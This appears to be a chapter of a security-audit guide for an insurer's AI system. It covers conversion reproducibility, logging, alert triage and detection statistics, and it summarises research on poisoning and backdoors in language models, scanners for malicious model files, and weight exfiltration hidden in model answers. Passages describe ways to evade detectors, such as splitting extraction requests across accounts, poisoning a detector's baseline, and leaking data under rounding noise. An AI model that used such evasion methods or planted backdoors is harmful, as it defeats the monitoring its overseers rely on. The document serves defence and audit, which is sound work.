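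In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) tested how often outsiders could repeat the conversion of public models from their original weights to GGUF, a popular format for compressed models. They examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of GGUF files. None recorded enough about the software environment to meet their standard for repeating the conversion, although the original weights and any calibration file appeared to be available for 148 of them.

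The researchers then tried to reproduce eight compressed files from one publisher, but the published information was enough for only one. After they supplied the precision of each part and the software's correct rounding setting, seven of the eight matched exactly on one common type of processor. When they recomputed one model's calibration file from the same text, none of its 186 entries matched the original exactly, and the differences changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights.

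The insurer has an advantage over these outsiders because it ran the conversion itself and can save the exact software it used. In the experiments, the same program on the same machine gave identical output every time. If the insurer's engineers kept no record of the conversion, they should convert the evaluated model again, record the conversion, and replace the served file with the new one. They should keep the old file in case the auditors need to investigate it.

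The auditors should not accept a file that is very close but not identical to the one they produced. Liu and Tsai found that harmless differences between computers could hide changes to about 0.2 percent of the weights in one small model. They also made tiny changes to the weights for a single word, which led the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their three statistical checks detected the changes.

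A successful conversion test does not show how the compressed model behaves. Compression changes the weights, so it can change the model's answers, and the evaluation report covers only the original. An attacker can also prepare a model that behaves well at full size but misbehaves once compressed. Repeating the conversion would reproduce the compressed model exactly, so the test would not detect the attack. The insurer therefore needs to repeat its evaluation on the 40 GB file, and the new report should include that file's hash. Until then, the auditors should report that the insurer is serving a model it has not evaluated.

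While they have the file, the auditors should check that the serving program has restarted since engineers replaced the model. They should also recalculate the transfer time under the egress limit, because 40 GB takes about 9 hours at 10 Mbit/s, not 31.

### Unchanged does not mean clean

A valid hash shows that a file has not changed since someone computed the hash, but the file may not have been clean then. The insurer's collection software hashes a forged letter on arrival like any other letter, so the forgery passes every later hash check.

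Wikipedia publishes copies of its articles on a predictable schedule. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker who timed edits to land just before each article was copied could have poisoned 6.5 percent of the English edition. Volunteers might remove the edits within hours, but the published copy would keep them, and checking it against its hash would not reveal the poisoning because the hash was computed from the poisoned text. The researchers proposed other defences, such as copying articles in random order or holding each copy back until moderators have had time to review recent edits.

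Signatures have the same limit, because a developer can knowingly or unknowingly sign a model trained on poisoned data. CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, and relies on users to stop trusting signers who make false claims. This can discourage dishonest signers, but the insurer would discover a false claim only after using the model.

If the auditors write that the insurer has "verified" its training data, board members may assume that someone checked the letters for forgeries. The auditors should instead write that dataset version 6 has not changed since 3 March, and that nobody has tested whether the letters were genuine when they arrived.

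## Logs and alerts as evidence of detection

A thief who copies a weights file leaves the original unchanged, so its hash still matches. The insurer can discover the theft only if a system records the access or the transfer, and someone notices the record in time. Auditors therefore check that the records exist and are reliable, and then look at what staff do with them.

### What the logs must contain

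Five controls in the AICM's logging domain can serve as criteria. LOG-07 covers which events to record, LOG-09 the content of each record, LOG-06 the clocks, LOG-10 protection of the records, and LOG-05 monitoring and response. For the insurer, they lead to a list like this:

| Event | What the record should show | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Reads of datasets and weights | Account, file, amount of data and address of the reader | Theft of letters or weights |
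| Training jobs | Who started the job, its dataset, code and settings, and where it wrote the result | Unapproved fine-tuning, or training on altered letters |
| Changes to the registry | Old and new entries, who made the change and who approved it | A different file behind an approved entry |
| Model loading and rollback | Machine, file hash, and the versions before and after | A tampered model, or the return of a withdrawn one |
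| Use of encryption keys | Key, account and the file it unlocked | Decryption by an account with no reason to read the file |
| Administrative actions | Account, command, and the setting before and after | New permissions, or logging that someone has switched off |
| Inference requests | Account, time, model version, size and, if the insurer keeps it, the text | Model extraction, or use of a stolen login |

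The Cloud Security Alliance wants logs to record successful attempts as well as failed ones. A log of only refused attempts would miss a thief who has an engineer's password, because the system would accept every request. The insurer should also review the list of events to log at least once a year and whenever the threats change.

To check whether log records contain enough detail, auditors can use the Australian Signals Directorate's *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, written in 2024 with agencies from eight other countries. It recommends recording the time to the millisecond, the device, the session, the source and destination addresses, the user, the command, and an identifier that links related events. If several engineers share the password to a training job's account, its logs could contain all of these fields and still not show which engineer used the account.

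The draft international standard for AI logs, ISO/IEC 24970, groups the events that should trigger a record into operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that the standard had reached its final draft and would support Article 12 of the EU AI Act, on record-keeping. Auditors should cite it as a draft until it is final.

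### Missing systems and missing hours

The auditors first compare the systems that exist with the systems that send logs. The insurer's cloud accounts and invoices show 62 systems that ran at some point in the past six months. The monitoring tool received logs from 53 of them. The other nine are the fraud team's training machine, the customer service team's server, a backup store, and six serving machines that ran for only a week after a storm brought in extra claims. Cloud software started those six automatically and deleted them, along with their logs, when demand fell. The auditors would have missed them if they had used only today's list of machines.

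A system can also send some logs and leave out the important ones. Cloud providers often log changes to a storage folder by default, but the customer has to switch on logging for file reads. To check for such gaps, the auditors pick an event they know about from another source and look for records of it in the logs. When the insurer's engineers compressed the claims model, they must have read the original weights, used the key that decrypts them, written a 40 GB file and loaded it on every serving machine. The auditors find records of every step except the read. Someone had switched on read logging for the claim letters but not for the weights, so the logs would not have recorded a thief reading the same file either.

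Next, the auditors count each system's records per hour over the whole period. The storage service usually sends thousands, but there are none from 7 to 10 March, when engineers were moving to new servers. The software that removes expired access stopped during the same move, so for three days some people kept access they should have lost, and the insurer has no record of what they opened.

Counting works poorly for a system that may have nothing to report for days. It can instead send a short message every few minutes to show that its logging still works. Numbering the records consecutively also helps, since a missing number points to a lost or deleted record. Another AICM control, LOG-14, calls for notifying the accountable person immediately when monitoring fails, so the auditors should ask who was told about the 7 March gap.

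The oldest records may also be missing by the time anyone discovers an incident, which can take up to 18 months. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that many systems overwrite old logs when they run out of space, and that default retention periods are often too short.

### Clocks and tampering

Suppose the training job's log shows the job finished at 14:00, while the storage log shows the job's account reading the letters at 14:04. Either one clock is four minutes wrong or someone used the job's credentials after it ended. If the insurer's clocks often disagree, analysts will blame the clock and ignore a real intrusion.

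LOG-06 therefore requires a reliable time source for all relevant systems. Auditors can test this by comparing the times that two systems recorded for the same event, such as a request that passed through the gateway to a serving machine. The insurer should have a written limit on the difference and an alert for any system that exceeds it. The logs should also use Coordinated Universal Time, because a log in local time repeats an hour when the clocks go back.

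Some attackers change or delete the logs on a machine after they break in. The usual defence is to send copies to central storage on a separate network. The auditors list everyone who can delete those copies or shorten their retention period, and compare that list with the people who run the training and serving systems. At the insurer, two platform engineers are on both lists. Either could copy the weights and delete the evidence, so the insurer fails LOG-10.

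The auditors can use an administrator's account to try to delete a record in a test folder with the same settings. The system should block the deletion and raise an alert. The auditors should also measure how long records take to reach central storage. If a serving machine sends its logs once an hour, an intruder has up to an hour to erase them.

### Detection rules for the five threats

Even complete logs don't lead to detection unless they are searched, and they are far too large for people to read. LOG-05 requires the insurer to correlate its logs and look for unusual activity. The auditors export the enabled detection rules and check that at least one covers each threat.

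| Threat | Example of a rule | What could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Many new letters share an unusual phrase, or an account other than the filtering job changes stored letters | A few hundred forged letters with varied wording and different senders |
| Malicious code in a model file or package | A program that loads models starts another program or contacts an unapproved address | Code that waits for weeks, or uses an approved connection |
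| Theft of weights | An account other than the training and serving jobs reads a weights file | A thief who uses the serving job's own identity |
| Model extraction | An account's requests differ from normal use in number or content | An attacker who spreads requests over many accounts |
| Takeover of the serving system | A setting changes without an approved ticket, or a machine stops sending logs | An intruder who reads requests from memory and changes nothing |

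A detection rule also needs logs of the activity it is meant to detect. The insurer's rule for theft of model weights is switched on and correctly written, but it can never raise an alert because the storage service does not record reads of the weights. An auditor who checked only the rule's settings would have passed it.

Rules that look for known malicious software can miss an attacker whose commands look like an administrator's. The Australian Signals Directorate describes Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that has attacked critical infrastructure since mid-2021 almost entirely with valid passwords and tools already on the victims' machines. To notice such an attack, the insurer needs a baseline, a description of what each account normally does. For instance, the training job should never log in from an office laptop. Auditors should ask for the baseline in writing and the date someone last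 reviewed it, because a baseline that predates the last two models may no longer match the system.

### Following alerts to closure

The auditors then follow a sample of alerts from the event to the closed ticket. The insurer's monitoring tool raised 2,400 alerts in six months, and the auditors take a random sample of 59. A separate alarm, which uses network records instead of storage records, raised 12 alerts about unusually large outgoing transfers. The auditors include all 12 because any of those transfers could have contained the weights.

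For each alert, auditors calculate two durations. The time to notice runs from the event itself until a person opens the alert. The time to act runs from then until someone blocks the activity or establishes that it was harmless. The time of the event has to come from the system's log, because the ticket shows only when the alert arrived. Some tools search the logs just once a day, so an alert can arrive hours after the event.

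LOG-05 calls for "appropriate and timely" action without setting a time limit, but the insurer can derive one. At its egress limit of 10 Mbit/s, the 40 GB model takes about nine hours to transfer, so staff have to notice and stop a theft in less time than that. They noticed nine of the 12 alerts within an hour. The other three went off at weekends and went unnoticed for between 38 and 61 hours, by which time a real thief would have finished copying the model. The median delay of under an hour doesn't show this, so the auditors should report the slowest cases beside it.

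Auditors should also read the reasons analysts gave for closing alerts. If an analyst closed 300 alerts in one minute with the comment "expected activity", nobody investigated them, and the short time to act shows only that the analyst was clearing the list.

Both durations leave out attacks that raised no alert. A team that misses every slow, careful theft could still report an average of 20 minutes. The auditors can find some of the missed attacks by investigating problems that came to light in other ways, such as customer complaints and outages. The IIA advised in its 2022 guide that security teams examine the causes of IT incidents for signs of an attack. If the serving system crashed in May and the team restarted it without investigating the cause, the auditors have found a case that the alert statistics omit.

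### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a busy service gets a million requests a day, of which 100 belong to an extraction attempt. Its detector catches 90 percent of the attack requests and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the others:

- real alerts: 100 × 0.9 = 90
- false alerts: 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- share of alerts that are real: 90 / 1,090 ≈ 8 percent

The detector is accurate, but harmless requests outnumber attack requests by about 10,000 to one, so its false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.009 percent for half its alerts to be for real attacks.

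At five minutes each, 1,090 alerts take 91 hours to review, which would require 12 analysts working eight-hour shifts every day. A team of two could review 192 alerts a day, of which about 16 would be real. The team could still miss the attack, because a single extraction request often looks like an ordinary question, and an analyst who sees the 16 separately may close them all.

At the insurer, which receives 50,000 requests a day, the same detector would raise only about 50 false alerts a day, or four hours' work. But on most days there would probably be no extraction attempt, so every alert would be false. An analyst who closes 1,500 false alerts a month will probably not read new ones very carefully.

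Grouping alerts by account greatly reduces the number to review. Suppose the million requests come from 100,000 accounts with ten each, and false alarms occur at random. On an average day, four or five accounts would get two false alarms, and an account would get three only about once in 84 days. An attacker who sends all 100 extraction requests from one account would trigger about 90 flags. A rule that raises an alert only after three flags on one account would therefore replace 1,090 alerts with a single one on most days.

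In practice, false alarms cluster in certain accounts. A broker who pastes in hundreds of letters will set off the detector repeatedly, but an analyst can check that account once and record the reason. An attacker can split the 100 requests among 50 accounts so that none reaches three flags. The insurer can make this harder by grouping accounts that share a payment card or network address.

Another approach is to judge requests in batches. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, convert each request into numbers that represent its meaning, and compare a batch of 1,500 with past normal traffic. In tests on public datasets, their detector wrongly flagged 0.3 percent of normal batches and caught every batch that consisted only of attack requests. It caught 94 percent of batches when a tenth of the requests were attacks, and 59 percent when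 a twentieth were. Six older methods, adapted to the same task, wrongly flagged 7 to 17 percent of normal batches.

Accounts still need to be separated when requests are checked in batches. If the service pooled its million requests, an average batch of 1,500 would contain less than one attack request, a far lower share than in any of the tests. Separate batches for each account would work better but can take time to fill. An attacker who hides ten extraction requests among 90 ordinary ones each day needs 15 days to send 1,500. A batch of 100 would fill in one day, but at that size the detector caught only about 5 percent of such mixtures.

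Auditors should ask for error rates measured on the insurer's own traffic. Liu and colleagues applied an older image-model detector to text without adapting it, and it flagged 52 percent of normal users and 49 percent of attackers.

### Keeping prompts or deleting them

If detection can take 15 days, someone has to keep 15 days of requests. Storage is not the main difficulty, since 30 days of answers at the insurer take up only about 6 GB, but the requests contain customers' medical and financial details. In the AICM, LOG-15 calls for logging the content of every input, but one of its audit steps checks that the logs do not capture sensitive research data or proprietary information without an explicit need and proper protection.

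AI developers have also disagreed with their business customers over whether to keep prompts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues for keeping them because some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as one that sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. Since June 2026, the company has by default kept prompts and answers for its most capable models for 30 days. Only a small group of approved reviewers can read them, and only in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags them. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access.

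Many regulated companies want zero data retention, under which the provider discards prompts and answers after processing them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) argues that storage requirements can conflict with these companies' security obligations and their commitments to customers. OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days by default, but approved customers can have their content excluded from those logs.

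OpenAI accepts that some risks appear only across several interactions, so the two companies disagree less than this suggests. Its Private Safety Processing system searches for patterns while the content stays on the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's systems encrypted with keys that only the customer controls. OpenAI's staff see the type and severity of a problem but not the text. The company began introducing the system on 22 September, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*.

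Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar compromise, in which records stay in the customer's own cloud account and automated systems search them and alert the customer's staff. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models* policy, eligible customers can have zero retention for some models until this system is ready. In both designs someone still keeps the requests, so an auditor who reads "zero retention" in a contract should ask who keeps them.

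If the insurer rents a model under such an arrangement, it has to investigate the alerts itself, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out, and the auditors should include those alerts in their sample. For the model it serves to its own customers, the insurer should not let those customers hold the logs, because the person extracting the model may be a customer, who would then control the evidence.

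A reasonable compromise for the insurer is to keep the full text for 30 days, let only a few people read it, record each access, and keep the account, time, size and model version for 18 months. If the insurer discovers an extraction attempt after a year, it could still identify the account and count its requests, but could no longer read them.

The auditors need to test deletion as well as retention. They can take a request that a customer quoted in a complaint 60 days ago and search for its text in the request log, error reports, monitoring tool and backups. A provider's promise to retain nothing is harder to check. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) describes how the security company Dragos sent nearly two million bait prompts and discovered breaches at three AI providers. McDaniel works for a company that sells tools to keep passwords out of prompts, but is right that zero retention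 is a promise and not a control. An insurer that relies on the promise should still keep claimants' bank details out of its prompts where it can.

### A quiet log

The insurer's rule for detecting unauthorised reads of the model weights raised no alerts in six months. The rule was receiving no data, so it would have raised no alerts even if someone had copied the weights.

The extraction detector should raise about 50 false alerts a day at the insurer, so a day with none almost certainly means that it has stopped working. For a rule that rarely gives false alarms, a day without alerts is normal and does not show whether the rule is working.

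A detector can also get worse without raising more or fewer alerts. Liu and colleagues mixed attack requests into the sample of normal traffic from which their detector learned. When these made up 1 percent of the sample, the false alarm rate stayed at 1.1 percent, but the detection rate for batches containing 5 percent attack requests fell from 60 to 31 percent. An attacker who was already active when the insurer recorded its baseline could weaken the detector in the same way without changing the alert statistics.

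The more likely a detector is to catch an attack, the more strongly a log without alerts suggests that none occurred. Suppose the auditors think there is a 10 percent chance that someone attacked during the year. If the detector catches half of all attacks, a year without alerts lowers that chance to about 5 percent (0.05 / 0.95). If it catches 90 percent, the chance falls to about 1 percent. If the detector is broken, the chance stays at 10 percent. The auditors cannot work out the detection rate from a log without alerts, so they need to test the detector on known attacks, usually harmless ones that they stage.

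## Planted attacks and laboratory experiments

Researchers have staged attacks on training data, model files and serving systems, and measured how often tools detected them. The insurer's auditors can use the results to decide which controls to trust and which to test more thoroughly, although most of the experiments used smaller models and different kinds of data than the insurer does.

### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

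A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Earlier research on poisoning usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

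The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the backdoor worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

The insurer fine-tunes an existing model, so another of the team's experiments is closer to its situation. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a request contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Without the trigger, the model behaved normally and did about as well as before on standard tests.

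The insurer has 100 times as many letters as the largest of these fine-tuning sets, and its model is almost nine times the size. Its auditors can plan around 250 letters, but nobody has measured how many an attacker would need in a case like theirs. A fraud ring that wants slightly higher settlements might also need more letters than an attacker who wants gibberish. Souly and colleagues tested only simple backdoors, one of which weakened with further training on clean data. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in a raw model survives the training that turns the model into an assistant.

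Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a backdoor planted in pretraining data can survive later training on clean data. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), of which 0.1 percent were poisoned, and then used only clean data to teach the models to operate a computer. The backdoor was meant to make a model issue a command that runs an attacker's program. When the trigger was text that can occur naturally in a user's request, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 percent of test prompts. With a rare string as the trigger, the figure was 10.5 percent. The smaller models were less vulnerable.

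The poisoned models almost never issued the command on prompts without the trigger, and scored about the same as clean models on capability tests. If the insurer's model had such a backdoor, its evaluation before release would probably look normal.

The 92.7 percent figure comes from an attack that used 100 million poisoned tokens, compared with about 420,000 in the 250-document experiment. The largest model still issued the command occasionally when the researchers cut the poison to 500,000 tokens.

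### Finding 250 letters among 10 million

Suppose 250 of the insurer's 10 million letters are poisoned. A random sample of 1,000 would include at least one of them with a chance of only about 2.5 percent:

1 − (1 − 0.000025)^1,000 ≈ 0.025

The auditors would need to read about 120,000 letters for a 95 percent chance of finding a poisoned one. At a minute each, that would take 2,000 hours, or about a year's work for one person. This assumes that the reader recognises every poisoned letter. A careful forgery looks like any other claim, and if readers recognised only one in ten, they would need to read about 1.2 million letters.

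The auditors can do better if they have a good idea of where to look. If all 250 letters came from customer accounts less than a year old, and those accounts sent 200,000 letters, a random sample of about 2,400 of those letters would be enough. But if the fraud ring used older accounts, that sample would include none of its letters.

If auditors recognise one forgery, they can search all 10 million letters for its phrases, sender and bank account. But if they find no forgeries in a sample of 1,000 letters, they should not report that the dataset is free of poisoning. The sample is large enough to rule out widespread problems, such as a filter that leaves names in 1 percent of letters, but an attacker can succeed with a small number of forgeries that the sample could easily miss.

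### Filters for poisoned data

A program can check every example in a dataset instead of a sample, but this helps only if it can tell poisoned examples from clean ones. Filters have performed very differently in experiments. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for captioned images that removed on average 98.4 percent of the poisoned examples in 19 test datasets, along with 5.4 percent of the clean ones. Three older filters caught between 7 and 47 percent of the poisoned examples on average.

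For text, *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports much worse results. The best filter found 39 percent of the poisoned examples, and a language model that judged each example's quality found 4 percent. The poisoned examples resembled ordinary, relevant training text, as a fraud ring's letters probably would.

Even a filter as good as the one for images would be hard to use in an audit. At the same error rates, it would catch 246 of the 250 poisoned letters but also flag 540,000 genuine ones, too many for anyone to read. The insurer could leave every flagged letter out of training and still have almost 9.5 million, but it would need to check that the filter did not remove nearly all letters of one kind, such as claims in a second language.

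Software can also examine the data and the model together. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave an AI agent a fine-tuning dataset, the model before and after fine-tuning, and tools for testing both versions. The agent scored the risk that someone had fine-tuned the model for harmful use. It audited eight malicious and five harmless fine-tuned models, 20 times each.

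With all its tools, the agent detected 56.2 percent of the malicious cases at a false alarm rate of 1 percent. It detected 23.1 percent with the data alone and 1.4 percent with only the ability to question the two models. Testing a model without seeing its training data is therefore much harder for an auditor, since the data may contain the clue about what to ask.

The false alarm rate is uncertain because the researchers measured it on only 100 audits of harmless models. One of the attacks that the agent had difficulty detecting from the data hid its harmful examples in a dataset that was 99 percent clean. In the insurer's case, the poisoned share would be 400 times smaller.

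### Tests for backdoors in finished models

If the insurer can't check the data, perhaps because someone else trained the model, it can look for a backdoor in the model itself. IARPA, the research agency for US intelligence services, began a programme on this problem in 2020. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe two main methods. Weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the weights, is fast but works best on small models. Trigger inversion, which works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour, did best in the programme's tests but needs a lot of computing power.

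Neither is a reliable check on a large language model. Reese and colleagues conclude that the traditional methods are impractical because there are too many possible inputs. They also consider completely removing a backdoor an unsolved problem. If the insurer finds one, it should return to an earlier validated model or retrain on clean letters rather than try to repair the weights.

Research on language models has made some progress since. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes research towards a practical scanner for open-weight models. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 21 percent (95 percent upper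 confidence bound). The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, a fifth the size of the insurer's model.

The scanner relies on a model reproducing some of the poisoned text it learned, which may not happen. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that only one of 512 text samples drawn from a model with a different backdoor was related to that backdoor. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that the insurer's model has no backdoor.

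Weight analysis has also improved, at least for small fine-tuned models. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) flagged every backdoored model in its tests. At first it also flagged two of six clean models because they were trained at a lower learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Correcting for the size of the changes removed these false alarms. The insurer would need clean models for comparison, preferably trained with its own settings. It could use earlier versions of its model if they were trained before the poisoned letters arrived.

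### Miss rates of model file scanners

Scanners that look for malicious code in model files have an easier task, because the code has to be somewhere in the file, but they still miss some of it. *PickleBall* (2025) compares several defences on 84 malicious and 252 harmless pickle files. ModelScan, a widely used scanner, missed 10.7 percent of the malicious files. A tool that opens each file and monitors what happens missed 47.6 percent. Two restricted loaders, which allow only approved functions to run, stopped every malicious file but also blocked 20 and 38 percent of the harmless ones.

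Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, ran four scanners, including their own, on 92 malicious and 959 harmless files. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three sharing sites in the spring of 2026. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, and checked how many of them were caught by other scanners. The last column of the table comes from Ali and Case, and the other figures come from *DITTO*.

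| Scanner | Files it could not read | Malicious files missed, of those it could read | False alarms | Seconds per file | Missed of the 41 malicious uploads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 20.7% | 8.4% | 4.9% | 0.16 | 71% |
| PickleScan | 1.7% | 0% | 28.7% | 0.21 | 44% |
| Fickling | 1.1% | 1.2% | 99.5% | 0.25 | 20% |
| DITTO | 0% | 0% | 0.7% | 4.2 | Not tested |
| ModelAudit | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 7% |

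ModelScan passed seven malicious files as safe and could not read another nine, so it failed to flag 17 percent of the 92. The insurer's auditors should count unread files as failed scans, look in the scanner's log for files whose scans ended in an error, and check whether engineers opened them anyway.

A scanner can miss a far larger share of new attacks than its benchmark miss rate suggests. PickleScan caught every malicious file it could read in one study but missed 44 percent of the malicious uploads in the other. The two teams also got very different results for Fickling. Ali and Case recorded only two detections on the 84 malicious files from *PickleBall*, while Qin and colleagues recorded almost no misses on a benchmark that includes most of the same files. The teams probably ran the scanner or interpreted its output differently, so the insurer should test the version and settings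 it uses.

Ali and Case used their own detector to find the 41 malicious uploads, so unsurprisingly it caught them all. A fairer test is a subset of 10,000 models, on which the other scanners together raised 565 alarms. Only eight of these models were malicious, and the new detector had found five of them. It runs each model and records what the model does to the computer, which takes a median of 12.3 seconds.

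A sharing site can't investigate hundreds of false alarms for each malicious file. The insurer can tolerate a higher false alarm rate because it downloads so few models. If it checks 30 files a year, a rate of 29 percent means about nine investigations. It could keep its rule that systems load only Safetensors files and also run two or three scanners on each file, which would take a few seconds of computing time.

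### Checking answers for hidden data

An intruder who controls a serving machine could leak the model's weights a little at a time by hiding them in ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes a check for this. A model picks each token partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value, or seed, that the insurer can record. The intruder has to change some tokens to hide data, so a second, trusted server can look for changes by processing the same request and answer with the same seed and comparing the tokens.

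Even uncompromised servers sometimes produce mismatched outputs because of tiny rounding differences, and an intruder can hide data among these mismatches. In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, the check limited the hidden data to less than 0.5 percent of what the intruder could otherwise send, so a one-day theft would take more than 200 days.

The second server can check all the tokens of an answer at once, which takes much less computing than writing the answer, and it needs to check only a random selection of answers. But it needs a trustworthy log of requests, answers and seeds, and the intruder must not be able to predict which answers will be checked. The insurer's auditors should therefore find out who administers the second server and who can see or change the selection. If the same engineers run both servers, one stolen password could defeat the check.

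Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, ask when a run of small disagreements should raise an alarm. Their method learns the normal rate from 250 honest answers and then adds up the evidence across answers. In simulations with four models, it detected every intruder who did not know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. A simpler rule missed all these attacks and raised an alarm on every honest stream.

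When the intruder knew the seed and leaked slowly, the method caught the faster leaks from two of the models but almost none from the other two within 250 answers. The fastest leak it never caught carried about 0.03 bits per token.

At that rate, stealing the insurer's 40 GB compressed model would take more than 500 years, assuming 50,000 answers a day of about 1,000 tokens each, but a 256-bit encryption key could be leaked in nine answers. Although the check protects a large model well, it does little to protect small secrets, so the insurer should keep keys and passwords off its serving machines wherever it can.

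The check may be more useful to the insurer for confirming which model is running. *Verifying LLM Inference* cites a closely related method that could distinguish a model compressed to four bits per weight from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Such a check could have shown that the insurer was serving a compressed model it had not evaluated.

### Running a planted test

Laboratory results can't show whether the insurer's alarms are connected or whether anyone reads them. A planted test can. To test the controls against theft of weights, the auditors could proceed as follows:

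1. They get written permission from the CISO, the owner of the systems and, if its terms require it, the cloud provider. The permission names the systems, the dates and the person who can stop the test.
2. They create a 40 GB file of random numbers and give it a name like that of a real model. They never use the real weights, because the test would then be a leak.
3. They put the file in a folder with the same permissions, logging and alarms as the weights folder, and use a test account to send it to outside storage that the insurer owns.
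4. They write down beforehand what should happen. The read should trigger one alert and the transfer another, and an analyst should block the account.
5. They set a time limit of nine hours, which is how long the transfer takes at the egress limit of 10 Mbit/s.
6. They delete the file and the test account, and check storage, backups and the outside address for copies.

The analysts should not know the date, or the auditors will measure how they behave when they expect an attack. But someone senior has to know, so that a convincing test does not lead staff to shut down the claims service or call the police. This test would have shown in a day that the insurer's rule for unauthorised reads of the weights was receiving no data.

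The other threats need different planted items:

| Threat | Planted item and place | Expected result | Time limit | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Invented letters with a marker phrase, sent through the customer website | A filter sets the letters aside | Start of the next training run | Delete every copy, and close the invented claims |
| Malicious code | A model file with code that only contacts an internal test address, in the downloads folder | The scanner rejects the file | Before any program opens it | Delete the file and any registry entry |
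| Model extraction | Requests that resemble extraction, from a test customer account | An alert names the account | One day | Close the account, and mark its requests in the logs |
| Takeover of serving | An unapproved change to a harmless setting, on a machine without customers | An alert reports the change | One hour | Restore the setting, and compare it with the approved one |

The poisoning test needs the most care. If the filter misses the letters and nobody removes them, the insurer will train its model on them. The auditors should keep a list of the letters' hashes and block the training job until every letter is gone. Restoring a backup could bring the letters back months later, so the auditors should also search the backups or keep the list for as long as the backups exist.

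A harmless marker still has to do the kind of thing that the control is meant to detect, which is why the file in the table contacts an address. The detector that Ali and Case built missed 16 test files whose code only printed a message, because it checks for harmful actions and printing is not one. If the auditors planted such a file, they might conclude that a good detector was broken.

To test a backdoor detector, the auditors would need a model with a backdoor. Since the number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share of the data, engineers could probably train one on a small copy of the dataset. The backdoor should trigger a harmless behaviour, such as answering in capital letters. The engineers should train the model in an isolated environment and delete it after the test, so that nobody can release it by mistake.

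### What 20 catches out of 20 can support

Suppose the auditors plant 20 dummy weight files at different times over three months, and the alarm goes off for all 20. The formula for clean samples of access records also applies here, so the auditors can report with 95 percent confidence that the detection rate is at least 86 percent (0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86). To support a rate of at least 95 percent, they would need 59 detections out of 59.

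The auditors should calculate a separate rate for the response. If the alarm goes off all 20 times but analysts stop only 17 of the transfers within nine hours, the lower bound on the probability of stopping a theft in time is 66 percent. The simple formula works only when there are no failures, so here the auditors need an exact binomial bound, which Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also use to set their normal rates. The three failures are exceptions to investigate even if management considers 17 out of 20 a good score.

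The calculation assumes that the 20 tests are independent. If the auditors copy the same file 20 times on one afternoon, they have in effect tested the alarm once, because if it works the first time, it will probably work the other 19 for the same reason. They should vary the hour, the account, the machine and the route, and include weekends. If they split the 20 tests among the five threats, each threat gets four, and detecting all four supports a detection rate of only 47 percent.

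The result also gives the auditors the detection rate they need to interpret a log without alerts. With a detection rate of 86 percent, a year without alerts lowers the estimated chance that someone attempted a theft from 10 percent to about 1.5 percent. But this estimate covers only attempts like the planted ones. A test with twenty large transfers from a storage folder doesn't show whether the controls would detect a thief who hides data in a model's answers for months. The report should describe the planted attacks next to the detection rate, or readers will assume that the rate covers every kind of theft.

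### Who should plant the attacks

Internal auditors can run a planted test without losing their independence, because testing an alarm is different from operating it. But they may lack the skills, and a mistake could damage a live system. The insurer's own penetration testers know its systems well, but they may work for the same CISO as the analysts they are testing. They could warn colleagues or, without bad intent, choose attacks they know the alarms can catch.

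In a reasonable arrangement, the auditors choose the attacks, the dates and the pass mark, and specialists carry out the attacks. The auditors keep the list of planted items and take the results from the logs themselves. If the security team is too close to the people under test, the insurer can hire an outside firm, preferably one that doesn't sell the detection tools.

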